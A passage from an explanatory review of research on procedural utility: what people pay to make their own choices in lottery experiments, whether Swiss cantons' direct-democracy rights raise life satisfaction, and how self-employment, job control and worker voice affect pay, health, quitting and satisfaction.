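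The method works only if the researchers have found each person's point of indifference, so they dropped 370 people for whom they couldn't identify one. A slight error for the others would leave choosing with some instrumental value, which they estimated at about 1% of the lottery's value among people who chose fairly consistently. The most consistent half of the sample would pay 76 points on average, with the same median of 12. Participants who trusted other people less were not noticeably keener to choose for themselves, which is also reassuring, because distrust should have raised the price if the outcome still mattered.

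Freundt and colleagues repeated the experiment in a Swiss laboratory with higher stakes. The mean was 43 points and the median was zero, but neither differed significantly from the online result.

They also checked whether psychologists' questionnaires could have given the same information. Scales of how autonomous, capable or in control people feel did not predict what they would pay. Age, income and education did not predict it either, but men would pay about 33 points more than women. A survey asking people whether they feel free to run their own lives is therefore a poor guide to what they would give up to make a particular choice.

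In a further experiment, people who gave up the choice left it to a coin toss instead of another person. The 195 participants valued the right to choose at 33 points on average, about half as much as before, and the median fell to zero. About 47% would still pay to choose. Among the most consistent participants, the mean was 15 points, too small to distinguish from zero.

The drop suggests that part of what people dislike is having another person decide for them. The meaning of the remaining 33 points depends on whether letting a coin decide gives up control. If a person who opts for the coin has simply chosen to randomize, the 33 points reflect a dislike of randomizing, and only the other 34, about 2.5% of the lottery's average payoff, are the price of control. The researchers think a taste for choosing could itself explain that dislike. The comparison is a little rough, because they recruited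 the coin group in 2023, well after the main sample, and excluded Americans from it.

### What people are paying for

If people mainly disliked being subject to someone else's decision, they should care less about control when no other person could take it from them. Ferreira and colleagues tested this by having 274 principals in France and Japan play the delegation game. Some faced a human agent, and others faced a computer program that always chose version A and set its effort at random. In a third group, the program decided on behalf of a human who only received the payoff.

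With a human agent, the premium was about 41 points in France and 19 in Japan. With the program alone, it was 37 in France and 41 in Japan. So replacing the human made little difference in France but roughly doubled the premium in Japan, which is hard to reconcile with the coin-toss result.

The researchers treated the premium in the program-only group as the value of self-reliance, meaning the wish to carry out one's own decision. To estimate the value of power, they compared that group with the one in which the program acted for a passive human, because the principal could affect someone else only in the second group. They estimated the value of independence by comparing the passive-human group with the ordinary game. Only self-reliance was a significant motive, and in Japan the estimates for the other two were slightly negative.

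"Self-reliance" may be too strong a label, however, because it covers whatever premium remains when no other person is in the game. A principal who applied the rule of thumb about equal effort would show the same premium when playing against a program, and the researchers would count it as self-reliance.

Neri and Rommeswinkel found that dislike of interference mattered most, using a design that could separate it from the wish to choose. Players bid for the right to pick a card. In one treatment, the bidder's own box held only one card, so winning gave her no choice between cards but stopped the other player from choosing for her.

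They also quantify interference. For a player with two equally likely outcomes, the basic measure is log₂(1/0.5) = 1 if the other player's preferences determine which one she gets, and 0 if a coin does, since a coin has no preferences. Their theory therefore fits the lower price that Freundt and colleagues found with a coin.

The order of events may explain why the experiments disagree. In the delegation game, the principal has already chosen a version and an effort level, so she would have to abandon her plan if the agent took over. In the card game, participants bid before they know which card they prefer. Ferreira and colleagues suggest that the wish to carry out a decision already made may crowd out the wish for independence. If so, an authority that overrules people's plans takes more from them than one that decides before they have made any. None of these experiments varied only the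 timing, so this explanation is still a guess.

People may want their payoff to depend on themselves even when they have no decision to make. In *The Control Premium* (2014), Owens, Grossman and Fackler let participants bet either on their own answer to a quiz question or on a partner's. Participants also estimated how likely each answer was to be right. They bet on themselves more often than those estimates justified, so overconfidence reflected in the estimates can't explain the result. The partner didn't know about the bet and had no authority over anyone. Pride in one's own knowledge could explain the result, though it would hardly apply to picking a lottery.

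Some people may also have an illusion of control, a belief that they can influence pure chance. In the delegation game, a separate test for this illusion did not predict the premium in either the original study or the replication. The illusion could more easily bias the method that uses equally good options. A participant who thinks she is lucky when she picks the lottery herself does so throughout the first stage, so she expects the same luck with A and B and can still be indifferent between them. She would then pay to pick in the second stage because she expects a better result.

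### Why the estimates differ

The published percentages have different denominators.

| Experiment | Average premium | Percentage of what |
|---|---|---|
| Bartling and colleagues | 16.7% | Value of the control lottery |
| Ferreira and colleagues | 13% to 25% | Average value of the two lotteries |
| Neri and Rommeswinkel | About 20% | Gap between best and worst payoffs |
| Freundt and colleagues | 5.2% | Expected utility of the lottery |

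The choice of denominator matters, but not enough to reconcile the estimates. The 18 points in game 1 are 13% of the control lottery's value, 12% of the average value of the two lotteries, and 15% of the 120-point gap between success and failure. The 67 points that Freundt and colleagues found are only 6.7% even as a share of the 1,000-point gap between lottery A's payoffs.

The delegation game is also harder for participants. They work out an effort level, and they give up that work if they give up the decision. They are more likely to make mistakes, since they must compare a gamble that includes a cost with one that doesn't. By contrast, a participant with two equally good lotteries has nothing to work out and no reason to prefer her own pick.

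The experiments differ even more in the share of people who value control than in the average value they place on it. In France and Japan, 89% of principals had a positive premium on average across the games, but only 54% of the online participants would pay to choose between equally good lotteries. A taste for deciding is unlikely to explain this gap on its own. Something else in the delegation game, perhaps attachment to a plan or a misjudged minimum, seems to push most people towards keeping control. The lower estimate is therefore the better guide to the value of choosing in itself, but it may be too low for the many real decisions that involve plans people have made and worked on.

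### The limits of small lotteries

A premium of 5% on a lottery worth a pound or so doesn't mean that people would give up 5% of their income to choose their own job, or 5% of their remaining years to choose their own medical treatment. Even laboratory evidence is mixed on how the premium changes with the stakes. The premium rose with the stakes in the delegation game, but when people chose between equally good lotteries, the better-paid Swiss participants offered slightly less than people online. People also express something about themselves when they choose a career or religion, but not when they choose between two lotteries.

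The experiments also measure the value of control to people who have already been offered it. Freundt and colleagues point out that a participant might be happiest if someone simply gave her a lottery without raising the question of who chooses. Once she has the option to choose, giving it up may feel like a loss, much as being refused a say may feel like an insult.

Freundt and colleagues measure only the value of one more choice, to participants who still decide what to eat, whom to see and how to spend their money. They note that if autonomy is like other goods, each extra bit of it is worth less to people who already have plenty. A person who would pay a penny to pick her own lottery might therefore pay a great deal to avoid having an AI make most of her decisions, even if it chose as well as she would.

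## Estimating the value of political rights from life satisfaction in Switzerland

Nobody can buy or sell the right to vote on a law, so it has no market price. Some economists have instead tried to estimate its value from how satisfied people say they are with their lives. Switzerland suits this approach because its 26 cantons hold much of the country's political power and differ in how much direct influence they give citizens.

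Swiss citizens can use an initiative to propose a change to their canton's laws or constitution, and a referendum to stop a new law or new public spending. Some cantons make this harder than others by requiring more signatures, allowing less time to collect them, or permitting referendums only on larger sums. The effect of these rights is easier to isolate by comparing cantons than by comparing countries, because cantons share a national government and differ in fewer other ways.

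### Rights and satisfaction across the cantons

Frey and Stutzer (1999), in *Happiness, Economy and Institutions*, used a survey of more than 6,000 Swiss residents that other researchers had carried out to study poverty. Average life satisfaction was 8.2 on a scale from 1 to 10, and 29% of people chose 10.

To measure political rights, Frey and Stutzer rated each obstacle to an initiative or referendum from 1 (high) to 6 (low) and averaged the ratings for each canton. Geneva had the lowest score, 1.75, and Basel-Landschaft had the highest, 5.69.

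People were more satisfied in cantons with stronger rights. After adjusting for age, sex, education, family, work and income, Frey and Stutzer found that each extra point on the index was associated with about 0.12 more points of life satisfaction and a 2.8 percentage point increase in the share of people who were completely satisfied. On that estimate, the share would differ by 11 percentage points between Geneva and Basel-Landschaft.

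Frey and Stutzer compared this with the effect of income and found that one point on the index mattered about as much as moving from the lowest income band, under 2,000 francs a month after adjusting for household size, to the next, 2,000 to 3,000 francs. Rights look very valuable in this comparison partly because income was only weakly linked with satisfaction. People in the top band, above 5,000 francs, were only 6.8 percentage points more likely than people in the bottom band to be completely satisfied. No income band had an advantage as large as the 11 points for the full range of rights, so the survey can't be used to price that range in francs. The comparison also doesn't show that anyone would give up the money in exchange for more rights.

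Even if political rights raise satisfaction, they could do so in two ways. Politicians who face referendums may follow voters' wishes more closely, which would give people better policies. People may also value having a say. Only the second would be procedural utility, and comparing satisfaction in the two kinds of canton can't show how much each contributes.

### Comparing citizens with foreigners

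In *Beyond Outcomes*, Frey and Stutzer tried to separate the two explanations by comparing citizens with foreigners, who made up 18.5% of the population and generally could not vote on cantonal policies. They first compared average life satisfaction in cantons that scored below 4 on the index with average life satisfaction in the other cantons.

| | Weak rights | Strong rights | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
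| Swiss citizens | 8.18 | 8.40 | 0.23 |
| Foreigners | 7.63 | 7.60 | −0.02 |
| Gap between them | 0.55 | 0.80 | 0.25 |

Citizens were more satisfied than foreigners everywhere, perhaps for reasons unrelated to voting. The relevant comparison is therefore between the gaps in places with stronger and weaker rights, which economists call a difference-in-differences. The gap was 0.25 points wider where rights were stronger.

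The groups might also differ in age, health or income, so Frey and Stutzer estimated a regression, which in simplified form is

W = βR + γF + δ(R × F) + controls + error

W is a person's underlying satisfaction, inferred from their answer on a ten-point scale. R is the canton's rights score, and F is 1 for a foreigner and 0 for a citizen. The controls include health, income, club membership, whether the person lives in a town, and the canton's main language. One extra point of rights raises a citizen's satisfaction by β and a foreigner's by β + δ, so −δ is the extra gain to citizens.

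The estimates were 0.097 for β and −0.067 for δ, so foreigners gained 0.030. Frey and Stutzer treated the foreigners' gain as the value of better policies and the remaining 0.067 of the citizens' gain as procedural utility. On this reading, about two-thirds of what citizens gain from stronger rights comes from having a say. Across the full range of the index, having a say would raise a citizen's chance of being completely satisfied by about 9 percentage points, compared with 6.5 for moving from the bottom income band to the top.

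The two-thirds figure is very uncertain. The estimate of δ is only 1.75 times its standard error, so a rough 95% range for the procedural part runs from slightly below zero to more than the citizens' whole gain. Frey and Stutzer's earlier paper used stricter significance thresholds to allow for the way the survey drew its sample, and this estimate doesn't reach even the 10% level by those thresholds. The result was stronger when they also adjusted for voter turnout, which raised the estimated extra gain to 0.090, or 2.37 times its standard error.

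### What the comparison assumes

The extra gain to citizens equals procedural utility only under some strong assumptions. Suppose stronger rights bring each group a gain o from better policies and a gain v from the procedure itself. Then

−δ = (o for citizens − o for foreigners) + (v for citizens − v for foreigners)

Frey and Stutzer need the first bracket to be zero, and foreigners to have no v at all.

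Citizens and foreigners may not benefit equally from the policies. Frey and Stutzer argue that cantons have little opportunity to discriminate against foreigners, because national law governs almost all the economic restrictions on them. They also cite research that found no serious tyranny of the majority in Switzerland. But citizens could gain more even without discrimination. Referendums are supposed to bring policy closer to what voters want, and only citizens vote. If foreigners want different schools or housing, the resulting policies will suit them less. Suppose citizens gained 0.060 from better policies, twice as much as foreigners. Procedural utility would then be 0.037, or 38% of citizens' total gain instead of 69%.

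Foreigners may also care about the procedure. Some may like living among people who vote on their own laws, even if they can't join in, which would make the comparison understate what citizens gain. Others may resent their exclusion more in a canton where their neighbours vote often, and then part of the gap would be a loss to foreigners rather than a gain to citizens.

Nationality isn't random either. Frey and Stutzer argue that it depends mainly on legal requirements, such as years of residence and knowledge of the language, so satisfaction is unlikely to determine who is a citizen. They accept that some foreigners who qualify choose not to apply. Those who most want to vote may be the first to become citizens, so the remaining foreigners may care less about voting. Foreigners who settle in Geneva may also differ from those who settle in a rural canton in ways that age and income don't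 capture.

### Having the right and using it

People might enjoy voting, or they might like knowing that they can. In *Beyond Bentham*, an earlier version of the same study, Frey and Stutzer (2001) predicted that having the right to vote would matter more than using it. People vote on a few days a year, but they always have the right, and it lets them decide for themselves whether to take part.

To test this, Frey and Stutzer added each canton's average turnout in 45 national ballots between 1992 and 1994 to their analysis. Turnout had no clear relationship with life satisfaction or with the gap in satisfaction between citizens and foreigners, and the estimated benefit of rights remained. They then looked at the number of ballots each canton had held on its own affairs. For a given level of rights, people in cantons with more ballots were slightly less satisfied. Frey and Stutzer suggest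 that frequent ballots may be a sign of conflict.

This is weak evidence that voting itself brings no satisfaction. The turnout figures are for whole cantons, so they don't show whether each survey respondent voted. Frey and Stutzer point out that people who enjoy voting may vote while others stay home, in which case both groups could be equally satisfied even though voting benefits those who vote.

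A right that people rarely use can also have instrumental value. A citizen who has never signed a petition may still be glad that she could help stop a bad law, just as a homeowner is glad of insurance she never claims on. Foreigners get some of this protection, but not for interests that citizens don't share. So the greater importance of the right doesn't by itself show that its value is non-instrumental.

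### Language and culture

The cantons with the strongest rights are mostly German-speaking, and those with the weakest are mostly French-speaking. If German speakers report higher satisfaction for cultural reasons, rights could appear to make people happier when they do not.

When Frey and Stutzer left political rights out of the analysis, they found clearly lower satisfaction in French-speaking cantons. When they put rights back in, most of that difference disappeared, and the estimated effect of rights hardly changed from the original analysis. They concluded that weaker rights largely explained the lower satisfaction there.

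However, using newer data from the Swiss Household Panel, Dorn, Fischer, Kirchgässner and Sousa-Poza (2008) found no robust relationship between rights and life satisfaction once they took language into account, according to *Does Satisfaction with Democracy Really Increase Happiness?* (Stadelmann-Steffen and Vatter, 2011). Dorn et al. proposed using the language people spoke at home, which is more informative than the main language of the canton. French and German speakers in a bilingual canton such as Fribourg have the same cantonal rights, so rights can't explain a difference in satisfaction between them.

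The two explanations are hard to separate because language and rights are strongly correlated. Stadelmann-Steffen and Vatter put the correlation at 0.82, so language accounts for about two-thirds of the variation in rights between cantons. Any estimate that adjusts for language can use only the remaining third.

Frey and Stutzer's historical argument only partly answers the objection. They argue that the rights developed from the mid-nineteenth century because people fought arbitrary parliaments and the influence of industrial pressure groups, not because citizens were happy. Cantons' rankings on the index also changed little between 1970 and 1996, so satisfaction in the 1990s is unlikely to have caused the rights. But lasting cultural differences could have led some cantons to adopt strong rights and their residents to report greater satisfaction.

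Comparing citizens with foreigners in the same canton solves this problem only if culture affects both groups equally. Foreigners who grew up elsewhere may not share a Swiss-German habit of giving high ratings, for example. Such a habit would widen the gap between citizens and foreigners in the cantons where rights are strong. Frey and Stutzer adjusted for language, but they assumed in their regression that it had the same effect on citizens and foreigners. Letting the effect differ would have been a better test, though with so few cantons the estimate might have been very imprecise.

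### Six thousand people in 26 cantons

The survey covered about 6,000 people, but everyone in a canton had the same score for rights. People in the same canton may also be affected by the same local economy or news coverage, so their answers aren't independent. For estimating the effect of rights, the effective sample size is therefore closer to 26, the number of cantons, than to 6,000.

Frey and Stutzer allowed for this by treating each canton as a cluster when they calculated standard errors. The overall effect of rights was then 3.05 times its standard error, compared with 5.08 without clustering. They also calculated each canton's average satisfaction, adjusted for its residents' characteristics, and repeated the analysis on those 26 averages, leaving out each canton in turn. The estimated effect of a point on the index was 0.079 with every canton included, fell to 0.058 without Vaud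 and rose to 0.100 without Ticino, so no single canton produced the result.

These checks support the overall association more than the estimate of procedural utility. That estimate depends on the foreigners in the survey. Frey and Stutzer's first paper included only 743 of them, an average of about 29 per canton, so a few unusually happy or unhappy foreigners could noticeably change the average in a small canton.

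Stadelmann-Steffen and Vatter object that Dorn and colleagues' statistical model did not allow for clustering within cantons. Ignoring clustering usually makes the effects of cantonal institutions look stronger than they are. This can hardly explain why Dorn and colleagues found no robust effect, because it would have made one easier to find.

### Satisfaction with life and with democracy

Stadelmann-Steffen and Vatter argued that if political rights make people happier, they should first make people more satisfied with how democracy works, a step both earlier studies had skipped. They tested this with a 2006 telephone survey in which 5,565 people rated both their lives and Swiss democracy from 0 to 10. They used a multilevel model, which estimates differences between people and between cantons at the same time.

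Before they adjusted for cantonal characteristics such as language, each extra point of rights was associated with 0.09 points of life satisfaction, close to the 0.12 that Frey and Stutzer had found with data from the early 1990s. After they adjusted for language, religion and the cantons' finances in various combinations, the estimate fell to between 0.01 and 0.03. None of their 12 models with these adjustments showed a substantive positive effect of direct democracy on life satisfaction.

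They attribute their result mainly to analysing the two kinds of satisfaction together, rather than to language. Their own figures suggest otherwise. The model that produced the 0.09 already analysed both together, and the effect of rights shrank only when they added the cantonal characteristics, of which language was the strongest. Their study is therefore best read as further support for Dorn and colleagues.

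The true effect of rights could be zero or nearly as large as it seemed before the adjustment. In one typical model, the estimate was 0.017 with a standard deviation of 0.042, which gives a 90% range from about −0.05 to 0.09.

The result was different for the use of rights. People in cantons that held more ballots were no happier with their lives but were somewhat more satisfied with democracy. Stadelmann-Steffen and Vatter estimated that going from one to 12 ballots a year would raise satisfaction with democracy by roughly 0.4 to 0.5 points. The evidence is moderate, since the 90% range clearly excluded zero in only two of the six models.

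They regard the number of ballots as the better measure of procedural utility, whereas Frey and Stutzer think people value the right itself. The finding that ballots don't increase life satisfaction therefore agrees with Frey and Stutzer's result. The effect of rights weakens once language is included, which is a more serious challenge to Frey and Stutzer.

Stadelmann-Steffen and Vatter also found that foreigners were less satisfied with their lives than citizens were, but more satisfied with Swiss democracy. They think this casts doubt on the idea that foreigners miss out on procedural utility, and suggest that people who can't take part may idealize the system. But foreigners could admire Swiss democracy and still wish they could vote. Frey and Stutzer's argument also depends on how the gap in life satisfaction changes with the strength of rights, and an overall difference in satisfaction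 with democracy doesn't test that.

Two cantons come closer to a test because they let foreigners vote on cantonal matters, Jura since 1978 and Neuchâtel since 2000. If voting gives people procedural utility, foreigners there should be better off, relative to citizens, than foreigners elsewhere are. Stadelmann-Steffen and Vatter found that satisfaction with democracy was lower in these cantons, by about the same amount for foreigners and citizens. But the survey included only 218 people from the two cantons, probably only a few dozen of them foreigners.

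Life satisfaction may be too blunt a measure. In the same survey, one extra point of satisfaction with democracy was associated with only 0.08 extra points of life satisfaction. Even if the first causes the second, raising satisfaction with democracy by half a point would add only 0.04 points to life satisfaction, which a comparison of 26 cantons could easily miss. People may care about having a say even if their health, family and work have far more effect on how they rate their lives.

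### Reforms and randomized votes

Following the same people through a political reform would remove much of the problem with language. A French speaker still speaks French after her canton changes its rules, so language can't explain a change in her satisfaction unless it also affects how people respond to the reform. Sarah Flèche took this approach in *Distaste for Centralization* (2015), which uses Swiss centralization reforms as a natural experiment, a change that researchers did not arrange but can study much like an experiment.

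Centralization is a good subject for such a study because comparisons between cantons can't separate local control from other political rights. Frey and Stutzer used a survey in which the chief administrators of 1,856 municipalities rated their municipality's autonomy from 1 to 10. For each extra point of autonomy, the share of residents who were completely satisfied was 3.3 percentage points higher. But cantons with more local autonomy also tended to have stronger rights to initiatives and referendums. When Frey and Stutzer controlled for these rights, the estimated effect of autonomy fell by about two-thirds and was no longer statistically significant. A reform that moved decisions from municipalities to the canton without changing rights to initiatives and referendums would separate the two effects.

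Such a reform still changes outcomes as well as procedures. If a canton takes over the schools, residents lose some control, but the schools may also get better or worse. A fall in satisfaction would show that centralization made people less content, but not that they missed having control. Comparing citizens with foreigners before and after the reform would help, although here again the two groups may want different schools. Timing also matters, because a canton may centralize when its municipalities are already in financial trouble, and people may adapt to the loss of control after a few years.

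Randomly deciding who gets to vote avoids the problem of timing and most of the problems with culture. Benjamin Olken's *Direct Democracy and Local Public Goods* (2010) reports a field experiment in Indonesia that randomized which villages held plebiscites, or direct votes, on local projects. Because of the randomization, villages with and without a plebiscite should be alike on average in language, wealth and local politics. The researcher can also see which projects the villages choose and check how much the vote changed the outcome.

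If villages with a plebiscite were much more satisfied but chose nearly the same projects as the others, better projects could explain little of the difference. Most of it would have to come from the vote or from something that accompanied it, such as learning more about the project. If the projects did change, comparing only villages that chose the same thing, such as a road, would undo part of the randomization, because villages that choose a road by plebiscite may differ from those that choose one in another way. Two roads may also serve different people. A road chosen by plebiscite might run past poorer houses, whose residents would have good reason to be more satisfied even if they cared nothing about voting.

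## Estimating the value of control and voice at work

Jobs differ in pay and in how much control they give people, and the stakes are far higher than in a laboratory lottery. If people accept lower pay for a job with more control, the difference in pay, which economists call a compensating differential, may measure what control is worth to them. Suppose a designer could earn £40,000 a year at a firm but chooses to earn £26,000 working for herself. If she knew both figures and the jobs differed only in who made the decisions, deciding for herself would be worth at least £14,000 a year to her.

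Wages in actual jobs rarely allow such a clean comparison. *Valuing Alternative Work Arrangements* (Mas and Pallais, 2017) found that Americans who could vary when they started and finished work earned about 6% more than similar workers who couldn't. This is probably because workers with skills that surveys don't measure get both better pay and better conditions, not because employers have to pay people extra to accept control over their hours.

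A wage gap also reflects the preferences of people who are only just willing to take the job, and they may be unusual. Mas and Pallais estimated that job applicants would give up 8% of their pay on average for the option to work from home. Only about 10% of hourly workers had a formal arrangement to do so. If these are the people who want it most, each of them would give up at least 21%, and a researcher who looked only at wages could mistake 21% for the typical value. The self-employed are a minority too, so they may give up much more pay for independence than most people would.

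### The earnings of the self-employed

*Does entrepreneurship pay?* (Hamilton, 2000) found that most entrepreneurs start out earning less than they would as employees, and that their earnings then grow more slowly. After ten years in business, the median gap is 35%, the same as the designer's. Hamilton concluded that self-employment has substantial benefits other than money.

One rival explanation is that the self-employed earn more than they admit. If the designer hides £6,000 of income from the tax office, she has given up only £8,000. Hamilton found a similar gap with three measures of earnings, and it remained after he adjusted for under-reporting, though any such adjustment depends on a guess about how much people hide.

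She may also have expected to earn £50,000. In that case she made a bad forecast and did not knowingly give up £14,000 for independence. Optimism is a better explanation for why people start businesses than for why they still run them ten years later, when they know what they earn. But by then some may stay because employers won't pay them what they could once have earned.

Others start a business for a small chance of getting rich. Suppose nine in ten owners earn £26,000 and the tenth earns £166,000. The median owner earns 35% less than an employee on £40,000, but owners also average £40,000, so a risk-neutral person gives up no expected income by becoming one. The gamble is more attractive still for someone who can return to a job if the business fails.

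Hamilton found that less able people moving into self-employment did not explain the earnings gap. Personality is harder to rule out. People who can't bear taking orders may be the ones who leave to work for themselves, in which case the gap would reflect how much they value control, not how much others do. If they also quarrel with their managers, they might earn less as employees than their qualifications suggest, and so give up less pay by leaving.

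Running a business also has other attractions. The economists Erik Hurst and Benjamin Pugsley studied why Americans start small firms and found that non-financial benefits were a common motive, but these included flexible hours as well as being one's own boss. Being one's own boss can itself be useful, since it lets the designer turn down dull clients and work when she is most alert. Those advantages belong to her expected outcomes, E[u(x) | p], although they don't appear in her accounts. Even a perfectly measured pay gap would therefore capture the combined value of all the non-financial benefits of self-employment, and v, the non-instrumental value of deciding for herself, is only part of that.

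*Being Independent is a Great Thing* (Benz and Frey, 2008) compared satisfaction instead of pay, and found that self-employed people were more satisfied with their work than people employed in organizations, whatever their income or hours. Benz and Frey took this as evidence of procedural utility, because employees are subject to other people's decisions and the self-employed are not. The comparison doesn't depend on people having forecast their earnings correctly. But the difference in satisfaction could have other causes. A self-employed person who reports an income of £26,000 may be living on more than an employee who reports the same, and her work may also be more interesting.

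Surveys that follow people as they leave a firm to work for themselves help control for personality, which stays much the same after the switch. But people don't switch at random. Someone who leaves because of a bad manager will probably be happier afterwards even if she doesn't especially value independence. The increase in happiness may also fade, so a survey soon after the switch could overstate the lasting benefit.

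### Job control and health

In 1979 the American researcher Robert Karasek proposed that work is most stressful when it combines heavy demands with little "decision latitude", meaning both the authority to decide how to do the job and the chance to use one's skills. According to this demand-control model, a surgeon under the same pressure as an assembly-line worker would be less stressed because she has more choice in how to respond to it.

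The Whitehall II study, which began following more than 10,000 British civil servants in the 1980s, linked low job control to later heart disease. Civil servants are useful to study because they share an employer and few do dangerous work. The researchers also had personnel managers rate each job, so the link can't come only from unhappy employees rating their own jobs harshly.

Rank is a more serious problem. Senior civil servants have more control, but they also earn more, live in better housing and often had healthier childhoods. Researchers who ignore rank may attribute the benefits of money to control. If they adjust for it, they may remove some of the real effect of control, since promotion brings more control. Poor health can also hold back a career, which would make low control partly a result of illness.

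Even if control protects the heart, people may not value it for its own sake. An employee who can take a break when she is exhausted may stay healthier because of the break, and in that case control benefits her as a means to better health.

### What job applicants would pay for control over their hours

To avoid the problems with ordinary wage data, Mas and Pallais ran an experiment while hiring for a real call centre in 2016. They asked about 7,000 applicants in 68 American metropolitan areas to choose between two job descriptions. In the main comparisons, one was a standard 40-hour office job, Monday to Friday from nine to five. The other had different hours or a different place of work, and the researchers randomly varied the difference in pay by up to $5 an hour. They told applicants that their choice would not affect hiring.

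Not everyone read the descriptions carefully. When the less attractive job also paid $5 less, 14.5% of applicants still chose it. People who choose at random will pick the better job half the time, so more than a quarter of applicants were probably not paying attention. If α is the share who choose the worse job by mistake and Y is the share who choose a given job, the corrected share is

(Y − α) / (1 − 2α)

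When α is 0.145, an observed share of 60% becomes 64%. The correction mainly changes estimates of how many people have very strong preferences, and has little effect on the average.

The table gives the average amount applicants would give up per hour, also as a percentage of the typical $17 wage.

| Feature of the job | Dollars per hour | Share of pay |
|---|---|---|
| Choosing one's own schedule | 0.48 | 3% |
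| Choosing how many hours to work, up to 40 | −0.22 | −1% |
| Option of working from home | 1.33 | 8% |
| Avoiding hours that the employer changes weekly | 3.41 | 20% |
| Avoiding irregular hours that the employer sets once | 3.42 | 20% |
| Avoiding a noon to 8 p.m. schedule | 2.39 | 14% |
| Avoiding weekend work | 3.27 | 19% |

The 20% of pay that applicants would give up to avoid the employer's discretion probably overstates how much they value control. They would give up just as much to avoid irregular hours that stayed the same every week, and almost as much to avoid a fixed schedule that included weekends. Mas and Pallais concluded that people disliked working evenings and weekends, and didn't much mind unpredictability once they had to work such hours.

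The comparison with weekend work comes closest to isolating dislike of the employer's discretion, because the weekend schedule is fixed. It leaves only 14 cents an hour for that dislike, but the estimate is very imprecise, with a 95% range of roughly −$1.50 to $1.80, and the two jobs have different hours. Some applicants may well have disliked the discretion itself, but the experiment gives little reason to think that this accounted for most of the 20%.

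Most applicants' lack of interest in choosing their own schedules is more informative. About 60% placed no value on it, although the quarter who valued it most would give up at least 10% of their pay. On average, applicants would give up 3%, which covers both the benefit of more convenient hours and any pleasure in choosing them. Unless choosing leads people to worse hours, the pleasure must be worth less than 3%.

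However, workers who choose their own hours can end up with worse ones. When Mas and Pallais asked a separate group of online workers to explain their preferences, those who preferred fixed hours typically said they liked having someone else set them. Some doubted that they would make themselves work enough. For them, the difficulty of managing themselves may hide the benefit of control.

The applicants were not typical workers, since 61% were unemployed and 75% were women. But Mas and Pallais found similar results in a nationally representative survey, in which people would give up an average of 2.5% of their pay to set their own schedules. That is even less than the 5% that people would pay to choose between equally good lotteries. The percentages have different bases, but the low value placed on setting schedules suggests that people may care little about controlling a decision when the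 usual result suits them.

### Asking factory workers for their views

Employees can also have voice without control, and researchers have studied this in randomized trials. *Expectations, Wage Hikes and Worker Voice* (Adhvaryu, Molina and Nyshadham, 2022) reports a trial at India's largest exporter of ready-made garments, just after its annual pay rise in 2016. Workers had expected about $23 more a month and got about $6. Interviewers from outside the firm invited 916 randomly chosen workers to answer a confidential survey about their jobs, pay and supervisors, and told them the firm wanted to know how satisfied they were. Another 955 workers received no invitation.

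The survey came too late to change the pay rise, much like the hearing held after the decision in Lind, Kanfer and Earley's 1990 experiment. Yet over the next five months, invited workers were about 20% less likely to quit at any given time. The effect was concentrated among workers whose pay rise had fallen furthest short of what they expected, and was not significant among those who got what they expected. The most disappointed workers also missed fewer days if they had been invited. This fits the common finding that people care more about procedures after a bad outcome. There was no sign that a chance to speak made disappointed workers angrier.

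The 20% estimate depends on adjusting for workers' characteristics, especially how long they had been at the firm. Without these adjustments, the estimated effect was smaller and not statistically significant. By the end of November, when 18% of all the workers had quit, the unadjusted gap in quit rates was about two percentage points, a relative difference closer to 10%. The researchers also did not register an analysis plan in advance, though they checked that other characteristics, such as education, did not explain the stronger effect on disappointed workers.

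Adhvaryu and colleagues compare the survey's effect on quitting with the effect of an extra $30 a month, when the average salary was about $104. They randomized the survey but not pay, and estimated the effect of pay by comparing workers who already earned different amounts. Better-paid workers may differ in other ways, so an actual rise of $30 could have had a much larger effect. The comparison therefore doesn't mean that workers would have given up $30 to take the survey.

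Managers did not see the results until the trial was over, so they can't have kept workers by fixing the problems the survey revealed. But workers didn't know that nothing would happen. Some may have stayed because they hoped for improvements, or because they thought the survey had caused some unrelated change. Others may simply have appreciated the firm's interest. So the trial can't separate the instrumental and non-instrumental value of voice.

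A related trial suggests that hope, or at least reassurance, is important. In *Sotto Voce* (2021), by Adhvaryu, Gade and colleagues, some workers could contact their employer anonymously by mobile phone. Only 5% reported ever doing so, but quitting was 10% lower and absence 5% lower than in the control group. The researchers suggest that workers valued having the option. But it may have been valuable mainly as protection, like a political right that people rarely use.

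In China, Sherry Wu and Elizabeth Levy Paluck tested a more active kind of voice, in which groups of factory workers held regular meetings and did most of the talking themselves. *Voice at Work* (Harju, Jäger and Schoefer, 2024) counts this among several trials suggesting that voice can raise productivity or satisfaction. But productivity is a poor measure of what workers gain. Workers may find a faster way to do a job during a meeting, which helps the firm even if they would rather have skipped it. Workers who set goals in such meetings also have some control over their work, so the benefits may not come from voice alone.

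### Worker representatives in Finland

Harju and colleagues studied a 1991 Finnish law that gave employees a right to representation in the management of firms with at least 150 workers. They used a difference-in-differences analysis to compare firms that had 150 to 250 employees in 1988 with firms that had 50 to 149, before and after the law.

The law is useful for studying voice because it gave workers little formal power. Their representatives most often sat on the firm's management team, where they could speak but almost never vote. In a 2020 survey by Harju and colleagues, fewer than 5% of representatives thought they could influence strategic decisions.

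The share of workers who moved directly to another job each year fell by 0.7 percentage points in the larger firms relative to the smaller ones, from a starting level of 9.7%, but this change was too small to distinguish from zero. Sick leave didn't change noticeably. Workers' ratings of their jobs rose slightly, by 0.15 to 0.18 standard deviations, which was just significant in one analysis and not quite significant in the other. Separations into nonemployment, used as a proxy for layoffs, fell by about two percentage points, and output per worker rose.

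These results may be consistent with those from India, although they look much weaker. The 95% range for moves to another job runs from a fall of 2.7 percentage points to a rise of 1.3, or from 28% fewer moves to 13% more. That range includes the 20% reduction in quitting among the garment workers. The Finnish estimate also understates the effect of having the right to representation, because some larger firms shrank below 150 workers and some smaller ones grew past that size. Correcting for this multiplies the estimate by about 2.5, to an 18% fall, but widens the range by the same factor. Many firms also had no representatives even when workers were entitled to them.

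The effect is likely to be smaller in Finland anyway. The Indian workers had few other ways to complain, whereas nearly all large Finnish workplaces already had shop stewards, and in a 2015 European survey Finnish workers reported more say over their own work than workers in any other country covered. A seat on a committee may have added little, which would also explain why Harju and colleagues found only limited effects when Finland extended shop-floor representation to smaller firms in 2008.

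The kind of voice also differed. Indian workers gave their own opinions to someone who had asked for them, while most Finnish workers had a colleague who spoke for them in meetings they did not attend. If people value being heard because it shows respect, speaking for oneself should do more good. Timing may matter too. The Indian survey took place weeks after a disappointment, when many workers were deciding whether to leave. The Finnish law took effect at the start of a deep recession, when unemployment rose from 3.5% to about 16.5% and even unhappy workers had reason to stay.

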